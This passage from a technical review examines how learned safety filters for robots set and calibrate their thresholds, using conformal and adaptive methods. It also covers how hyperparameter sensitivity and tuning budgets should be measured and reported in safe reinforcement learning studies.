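If new states resemble the calibration states, V minus the threshold will be a lower limit on the fallback's actual result at least 94% of the time. That guarantee applies to one state at a time, not to a whole drive. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that it may also fail in practice, because the calibration trajectories came from a filter with a threshold of 0.

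They trained five filters with identical settings and different seeds, and tested each in 50 episodes:

| Filter | Calibrated threshold | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

The same rule gave thresholds that differed by a factor of almost three, so a threshold from one training run shouldn't be reused for another. The filter with the strictest threshold also had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that filter 2 switched to its fallback too early, in states the fallback had rarely encountered in training. Another possible explanation is that the calibration gives the strictest thresholds to the filters with the largest errors, and raising the threshold doesn't improve a poor fallback. The results in the table don't distinguish between these explanations.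 Making the rule stricter for a given filter didn't steadily reduce violations either, though 50 episodes are too few to show a clear trend.

When all five filters were combined and the car followed whichever fallback looked safest at each step, violations occurred in 4% of episodes. This was close to the best single filter's rate, and it didn't require knowing in advance which filter was best. Picking filter 3 after seeing the table would be another case of selection. Its single failure in 50 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, even before correcting for choosing the best of five.

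The second phase is a fresh test of the final system. The team fixes the policy and the threshold, draws N new starting states from the conditions of use, and counts the number of episodes k with a violation. They describe the probability that a future episode is safe by the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1)

With no failures, the 5% point of this distribution is 0.05^(1/N), the same bound derived in the third section for clean tests. The second phase measures the behaviour that the new threshold produces and needs no assumption about the accuracy of V. It does assume that the starting states and disturbances match those in use. The tester must still choose the error rate for the first phase and the number of episodes for the second. Certifying several versions and keeping the best turns the second phase back into a sweep.

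### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

Adaptive conformal inference keeps calibrating after deployment. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a filter that they call ACoFi. Each step works like this:

1. Before acting, the filter predicts the safety value of the chosen action.
2. After the next camera image arrives, it computes an updated value and records how much the prediction was too high.
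3. It sets a margin q from the recorded errors, large enough to cover all but a share a of them.
4. If the latest error was larger than the margin in force at the time, it lowers a, which makes the next margin larger. Otherwise it raises a slightly.
5. It lets the nominal policy act only if the predicted value of its next action exceeds q plus a small fixed allowance and a term for the robot's current safety.

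The update in step 4 is

a ← a + λ(α − error)

where error is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With the study's values for the Dubins car, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers a by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. One error therefore cancels four correct steps, which keeps the long-run error rate at 20%. If a falls close to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

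This removes the need for exchangeability, and the guarantee holds even when conditions change. However, it limits only the long-run share of steps on which the nominal policy brings the *learned* safety value below a chosen minimum, and does not directly limit collisions. The filter checks its predictions against later estimates from the same network, so an obstacle that the network never represents may produce no errors to learn from. The limit is also loose over short runs. If a starts at 0.2, the theorem allows an excess of 17/T after T steps, or about 3 percentage points after 600 steps and 17 after 100.

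Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated Dubins car, in 16 runs of about 600 steps for each condition. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the learned safety value was too low, with the number of steps under the fallback in brackets:

| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 (10.2) | 0.0 (22.3) |
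| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 (13.9) | 2.0 (22.2) |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 (18.4) | 1.7 (25.7) |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 (18.2) | 2.4 (25.7) |

The car reached all its goals in every run, so the extra interventions did little harm. But ACoFi used the fallback more often in every condition, and a stricter fixed threshold might have had the same effect. The results are also a weak test of the guarantee, because even the unfiltered car had too low a value on only about 3% of steps, far below the permitted 20%.

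A harder Safety-Gymnasium task, in which a car uses camera images to drive to goals among obstacles, gives better evidence for the adaptive rule. With the fixed threshold, the safety value was too low on an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps, and the car used the fallback on 435. ACoFi with α = 0.2 reduced these numbers to 36 and 424, so it seems to have timed its interventions better, at least by the learned safety measure. With either filter, the car reached only about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without one, and the tables don't report collisions.

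The user still has to choose α, λ, the starting value of a and the minimum safety value. The study varied α from 0.1 to 0.5 on the harder task, and smaller values generally gave fewer low-value steps. The team set the fixed threshold to 0.1 for the Dubins car and 0.01 for the harder task because they had seen these values give the best balance of safety and task performance. They don't say which runs they based this on. If they used the reported runs, this choice would favour the fixed threshold and make ACoFi's advantage look smaller than it is.

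### Adjusting the threshold during training

Günster and colleagues tested D-ATACOM on the cart-pole, navigation and air hockey. The method adapts its threshold δ to the violations that occur during learning. Its safety function predicts future violations, so here a higher threshold is more lenient. The ideal threshold would be 0, but the network's predictions are always slightly positive, so a threshold of 0 would leave the robot almost no freedom to explore.

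After each episode, the method adds up the discounted cost that actually followed each state and compares it with a budget. It then moves δ towards

predicted cost − (observed cost − budget)

Suppose the predicted cost is 10, the observed cost is 8 and the budget is 5. The episode exceeds the budget by 3, so δ moves towards 7, and states with a predicted cost of 10 become disallowed. If the observed cost were 2, δ would move towards 13 and those states would be allowed. With exact predictions, δ would settle at the budget.

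The predicted cost in this rule is deliberately pessimistic because it averages only the worst share of possible outcomes. The user sets that share, called the "accepted risk". If costs follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, an accepted risk of 0.1 adds about 1.75 standard deviations to the expected cost, while 0.9 adds only about 0.2. A lower accepted risk made the navigating robot safer when δ was fixed. With an adaptive δ, the accepted risk mattered mainly early in training, because δ rose or fell to compensate.

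On air hockey, the team compared the adaptive rule with several fixed thresholds. Low fixed values slowed learning and also delayed safe behaviour, because a robot that explores little learns little about where the constraints are. High values led to more violations. The adaptive threshold started high and fell during training, which gave a good compromise. When the team added noise and damping that the robot's model left out, the reward fell but safety stayed about the same. The robot had trained under those disturbances, so this doesn't test whether a finished threshold would work under new ones.

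Unlike the conformal methods, the rule gives no bound on the probability of a violation. It needs a reasonable model of the robot's dynamics, a simulator in which violations do no harm, and a budget that the robot can meet. On the cart-pole, budgets of 0.1 and 5 made the method so cautious that it balanced the pole at the starting point and never moved towards the goal. WCSAC, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, was much less sensitive to its budget.

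The adaptive rule therefore requires choosing a budget instead of a threshold, and the best budget varied by task. The team settled on 40 for the cart-pole, 0 for navigation and 1 for air hockey. Each step with the pole hanging straight down uses 1 unit of the budget, so a budget of 40 would permit at least 40 such steps in an episode. That makes exploration possible but is too loose for a safety standard. The team ran the four competing methods on the cart-pole with a budget of 5 and tried no other value for two of them.

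Günster and colleagues searched for these settings with 10 training seeds and reported final results with 25, but they don't say whether the 25 include the original 10. If they do, the search didn't use the other 15, and comparing the two groups would show how much the search inflated the chosen settings' results on the original 10.

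## How should sensitivity to these parameters be reported?

Günster and colleagues tuned their method's cost budget separately for the cart-pole, navigation and air hockey tasks. Their results don't show how much worse the method would do with one budget for all three, which matters to anyone with a new robot that has no tuned budget yet. Two methods published in 2024 address the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, but both were designed for reward and need changes before they can be used for safety.

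### The gain from tuning for each task

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the difference between two averages. Let h be a setting, meaning one combination of parameter values, and let Γ(e, h) be its normalised score on task e. With |E| tasks, the sensitivity is

Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

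The first term uses the best setting for each task. The second uses the single setting with the highest average over all tasks. Φ can't be negative, and it is zero if one setting is the best on every task.

Suppose a filter has three possible thresholds and a team tests each on three tasks:

| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Threshold C | Best for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
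| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Tuning the threshold for each task gives an average of 0.87. The best shared threshold, B, gives 0.70, so 0.17 of that first average depends on tuning for each task.

Even 0.70 is optimistic for a new task, because the team chose B after seeing the results on all three tasks. A fairer estimate comes from choosing a setting on two tasks and testing it on the third. B scores best on tasks 1 and 2 and gets 0.6 on task 3. C scores best on tasks 2 and 3 but gets 0.4 on task 1. B and C tie on tasks 1 and 3, and on task 2 B gets 0.8 and C gets 0.6. The average score on the task left out is therefore at most 0.60.

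Normalisation is necessary because returns have different scales. In the experiments of Adkins and colleagues, a good average return was above 2,000 for a simulated running robot and about 35 for a swimming one. They convert the average return p of a setting into

Γ = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

where p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task, across every method and setting.

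They applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or learning signals, which many people believe makes tuning easier. They tried five values for each of four parameters, giving 625 settings, and trained each setting 200 times on five simulated robots. No variant raised the tuned score while lowering the sensitivity. Three of them, which rescale the estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised both the score and the sensitivity.

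For two of those three variants, the sensitivity Φ rose by more than the tuned score did. The score of the best shared setting is the tuned score minus Φ, so it was lower for these two than for plain PPO. They would have looked like improvements in a paper that tuned for each task, but a user with one setting for all five robots would have done better with plain PPO.

### One setting for every task

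Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and compare methods only at their best shared setting. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Convert each result into the share of all results on that task that are lower.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average over the tasks.
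4. Run that setting many more times and report only the new results.

To test the procedure, they ran four learning methods 250 times at every setting on six small tasks, including the cart-pole. They treated the ranking from all 250 runs as the truth, then drew small samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With conventional tuning for each task and three runs per setting, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the methods wrongly on Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, and 7% did so on the cart-pole. With 30 runs, 22% still did so on Acrobot, but none did on the cart-pole. Of the six tasks, the cart-pole was the easiest on which to rank the methods correctly, so it's a poor guide to how many runs other tasks need.

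With three tuning runs and 250 final runs, the new procedure gave the same overall ranking as the benchmark gives with all its data in all 10,000 cases. Rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. One of the neural-network methods looked reliable under conventional tuning for each task, but under the new procedure, its best shared setting did worse than a random policy on two of the six tasks.

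Using few runs also distorts Φ. Suppose 20 thresholds are equally good on three tasks, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On each task, the highest-scoring threshold will look about 0.19 better than it is. The threshold with the highest average over the three tasks will look only about 0.11 better than it is, because averaging reduces the noise. The measured Φ will therefore be about 0.08, even though the true value is zero. Patterson and colleagues found this pattern in their data for one method. With ten or fewer runs, tuning for each task had several times the bias of choosing a shared setting.

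### Changes for safety

Both measures score results relative to other results, which would hide how dangerous a setting is. Suppose the violation rate per episode ranges from 0.1% to 0.2% on one task, depending on the threshold, and from 10% to 60% on another. If those are the 5th and 95th percentiles, normalisation maps both ranges to the same scale from 0 to 1. The worst threshold on the first task would then score far below the best one on the second, although its violation rate is 50 times lower. Violation rates already share a scale, so they don't need normalising.

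Averaging over tasks can also hide a high violation rate on one of them. A threshold with no violations on two tasks and a 3% violation rate on the third has the same average as one with 1% on each. If the limit is 1% on every task, only the second is acceptable. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the setting with the best score on its worst task, maxₕ minₑ Γ(e, h), which suits safety better. In their tests, this gave similar results to averaging, with slightly less variation.

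A more direct approach is to apply the safety limit first and then compare returns. Suppose the scores in the three-task example are returns, and the limit allows violations in at most 1% of episodes on each task. All three thresholds meet the limit on task 1, B and C meet it on task 2, and only C meets it on task 3. The tuned average is still 0.87, but C is the only threshold the tasks can share, and its average is 0.63, so the loss from sharing grows from 0.17 to 0.23. If no threshold met the limit on all three tasks, the loss would be undefined, and the study should report that no shared threshold is safe. This version is a proposal, not an established measure.

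The average over training runs can also be misleading. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, an early method that combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, on the cart-pole with a software library's default settings. About 70% of the runs had returns around 20 and the rest around 250, so the mean described neither group. The best learning step size also depended on the criterion, with 2⁻⁹ giving the highest average return and 2⁻⁷ being better for avoiding very poor runs. A study should choose its criterion before the sweep, and avoiding very poor runs is usually more relevant to safety.

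Failed training runs should also stay in the results. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting at which more than 10% of runs diverged, meaning that learning became numerically unstable. For the other settings, they averaged over the runs that did not diverge. This is defensible in a study of reward, but in a safety study a diverged run may produce the kind of controller that the test is supposed to detect.

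Three tuning runs were enough to rank methods by reward, but if one training run in five produces an unsafe controller, there is a 51% chance that all three runs will produce safe controllers and the problem will go undetected.

### The safety bias in SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues published a sweep for their training method, SB-TRPO. At each update, the method works out the largest cost reduction it could achieve and requires a fixed share of it, called the safety bias, β. At β = 1 the update must reduce the cost as much as it can, and lower values leave more room to improve the reward.

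The team tried values of β from 0.6 to 0.9 and plotted the policies by reward and safety probability, the share of episodes without a violation. The policies lay close to a straight line, and raising β moved them along it from reward towards safety. The main results use 0.75 on every task, which is more informative than using a different value for each. The team doesn't report using separate tasks or seeds to choose that value.

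Wagner and colleagues conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to β. The straight line shows that changing β trades reward for safety at a fairly steady rate, but safety can still change a lot. They also tested a version of the method that learns to estimate future rewards and costs. On the task where a car drives to goals among hazards, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased this version's safety probability from 0.40 to 0.62 and cut its safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Judging by these five-seed averages, only the higher value would meet a requirement that 60% of episodes be free of violations.

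Wagner and colleagues ran the ten competing methods with the default settings of SafePO, a library of safe learning methods, and set the cost limit to zero. They point out that with a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but not fall, which makes the results highly sensitive to its starting value. Yet they used the library's starting value of 0.001 without tuning it.

They did run four of the baselines on four tasks with a cost limit of 15. The results for one of them, C-TRPO, show how much a single parameter can matter. Each cell gives the safe reward, followed by the safety probability:

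| Task | C-TRPO, limit 0 | C-TRPO, limit 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, driving to goals | −2.2; 0.88 | 1.2; 0.66 | 1.6; 0.68 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | −1.4; 0.83 | 0.48; 0.58 | 0.33; 0.79 |
| Car, driving in a circle | 0.54; 0.97 | 11; 0.69 | 7.5; 0.99 |
| Swimmer with a speed limit | −18; 0.97 | 0.05; 0.01 | 48; 0.98 |

On the first task, the looser limit brought C-TRPO from a negative safe reward to nearly the same result as SB-TRPO, but on the swimmer it led to violations in almost every episode. Neither limit suits all four tasks, and Φ measures this kind of sensitivity. A limit between 0 and 15 might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

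Wagner and colleagues object to tuning the cost limit at all, because a positive limit explicitly permits violations. That is a good reason not to define safety by the limit, but a tester who counts violations separately can treat it as an internal training parameter, like β. SB-TRPO may well keep its lead after equal tuning, especially on the swimmer, but this comparison can't establish that because only one side had its main parameter tuned.

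### Which parameters matter, and where

Tuning two methods equally can reverse their ranking. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. On 49 of these datasets, the method BCQ ranked above the method IQL when both used published or recommended settings, but below it after tuning. The study measured only reward, and its methods learn from fixed recordings, so its numbers don't carry over to safety filters. It is still the broadest evidence here on which parameters deserve attention.

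For each method and task, Omi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation ρ between each parameter and the score, and then its share of the total:

share of parameter h = |ρₕ| / Σⱼ |ρⱼ|

One to three parameters usually accounted for most of the sensitivity. In one method with 12 tuned parameters, the top three typically accounted for 75% of the total, compared with 25% if all 12 had mattered equally.

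The most important parameters changed from task to task. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every method. On robot and maze tasks, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ, and network size mattered most for another method. Even within one method, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions taken before replanning mattered more on several tasks. A team that tunes only the learning rate, or only the parameter that mattered on the cart-pole, can therefore miss the most important one.

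Rank correlation can miss a threshold's effect because it detects only scores that mostly rise or mostly fall as the threshold changes. If a lenient threshold causes crashes, a strict one stalls the robot and the best lies halfway between, the correlation can be close to zero even though the threshold strongly affects the score. Plotting the score against the threshold shows the effect.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, settings and seeds had about equal effects. Running more seeds at one setting shows how much chance affects training there, but not what happens at another setting.

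### A usable report

The following table shows invented results from a threshold sweep, where a higher threshold makes the filter stricter. The team decided beforehand that at most 1% of episodes may contain a violation, and ran 1,000 independent test episodes at each threshold.

| Threshold | Episodes with a violation | 95% upper bound | Average return | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
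| 0 | 62 | 7.6% | 92 | 2% |
| 1 | 14 | 2.2% | 90 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8% | 86 | 9% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3% | 71 | 21% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6% | 38 | 55% |

A paper that reported only threshold 3 could claim 1,000 episodes without a violation. The whole table shows that threshold 2 also meets the limit with a much higher return, and that threshold 1 does not. A full report would contain:

- The violation rate, return and intervention rate at every threshold tested. A single result doesn't show whether a small change would make the robot unsafe. The return and intervention rate show whether the filter achieves safety by stopping the robot from doing its task.
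- The range of thresholds that meets a limit stated in advance, here 2 to 4. A wide range leaves room for error when someone sets up the filter again. If the team picks the limit after seeing the results, it can choose one that its favourite threshold happens to meet.
- The range it searched, how it chose the values, and how many settings, seeds and episodes it used. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it. The number of attempts also shows how much room there was for a lucky winner.
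- The same tuning budget for every baseline, with its search range. Otherwise the comparison may measure how much effort each method received. Equal numbers of trials are a reasonable start, although a method with more parameters may need more.
- Results on at least one task that played no part in choosing the settings. In the three-task example, the average fell from 0.70 to at most 0.60 on tasks left out of the choice.

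The thresholds of different filters have no common unit, so the report should also give the intervention rate at each end of the acceptable range, here 9% and 55%. Readers can then compare the ranges across filters.

Testing several thresholds against one limit also increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. A team can control this without a stricter bound by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts with the threshold it expects to be safest, moves towards more lenient ones and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe threshold can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. In the table, the team would accept 4, 3 and 2 and stop at 1. The strictest threshold isn't always the safest, and if the team starts there and it fails, the procedure ends with no thresholds accepted.

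### What a small study can do

Full sweeps can take a lot of computing. The PPO experiments of Adkins and colleagues took more than 4.3 million training runs and about 4.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million processor-hours. By contrast, Patterson and colleagues estimate that their whole comparison on six small tasks would cost about $40 on rented computers. It took 1,762 processor-hours, of which around 1,100 went into the final tests rather than the sweep. Conventional tuning with ten runs per setting takes 2,208.

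Studying a filter's threshold takes less computation than studying most parameters because a tester can change it without retraining. Suppose a team trains five filters on each of three tasks and tests each filter at seven thresholds, running 200 episodes of 300 steps at each threshold. This takes 21,000 episodes, or 6.3 million steps, less than a third of the 20 million steps Wagner and colleagues used to train a single policy. The 1,000 episodes per task and threshold come from only five filters, so the team should report the results for each filter.

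Other parameters require a new training run for every value. Varying them all at once in a random search is more practical than running a complete grid. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 random or guided trials gave most of the improvement in the best score on robot and maze tasks, although the ranking of the methods kept changing after that. A team that can't run 25 trials could double and halve the two or three parameters it considers most important, and list those it didn't vary. This would miss interactions between parameters, but it would reveal a result that holds at only one value.

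Settings from earlier studies can also save work. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of trials from other tasks and used the median of each parameter as a new default. On 25 tasks not used to choose these defaults, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 after full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any tuning on the new task. A raw safety threshold is poorly suited to reuse because its scale changes with the safety function, so it would make more sense to carry over a permitted error rate and recalibrate the threshold.

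Using fewer tasks is riskier. When Patterson and colleagues simulated studies that tuned on two of the six tasks with three runs per setting, only about 40% of those studies found the correct overall ranking. In Omi and colleagues' data, about a quarter of random selections of 10 datasets produced a different winner from the full set of 57 robot and maze datasets.

With only one task, the two terms of Φ are identical, so the sensitivity is always zero. A team that has only a cart-pole can still get a useful measurement by treating different pole lengths, noise levels and starting positions as separate tasks and keeping one of these variants out of the tuning. The result would apply to changes in that cart-pole, not to other robots.
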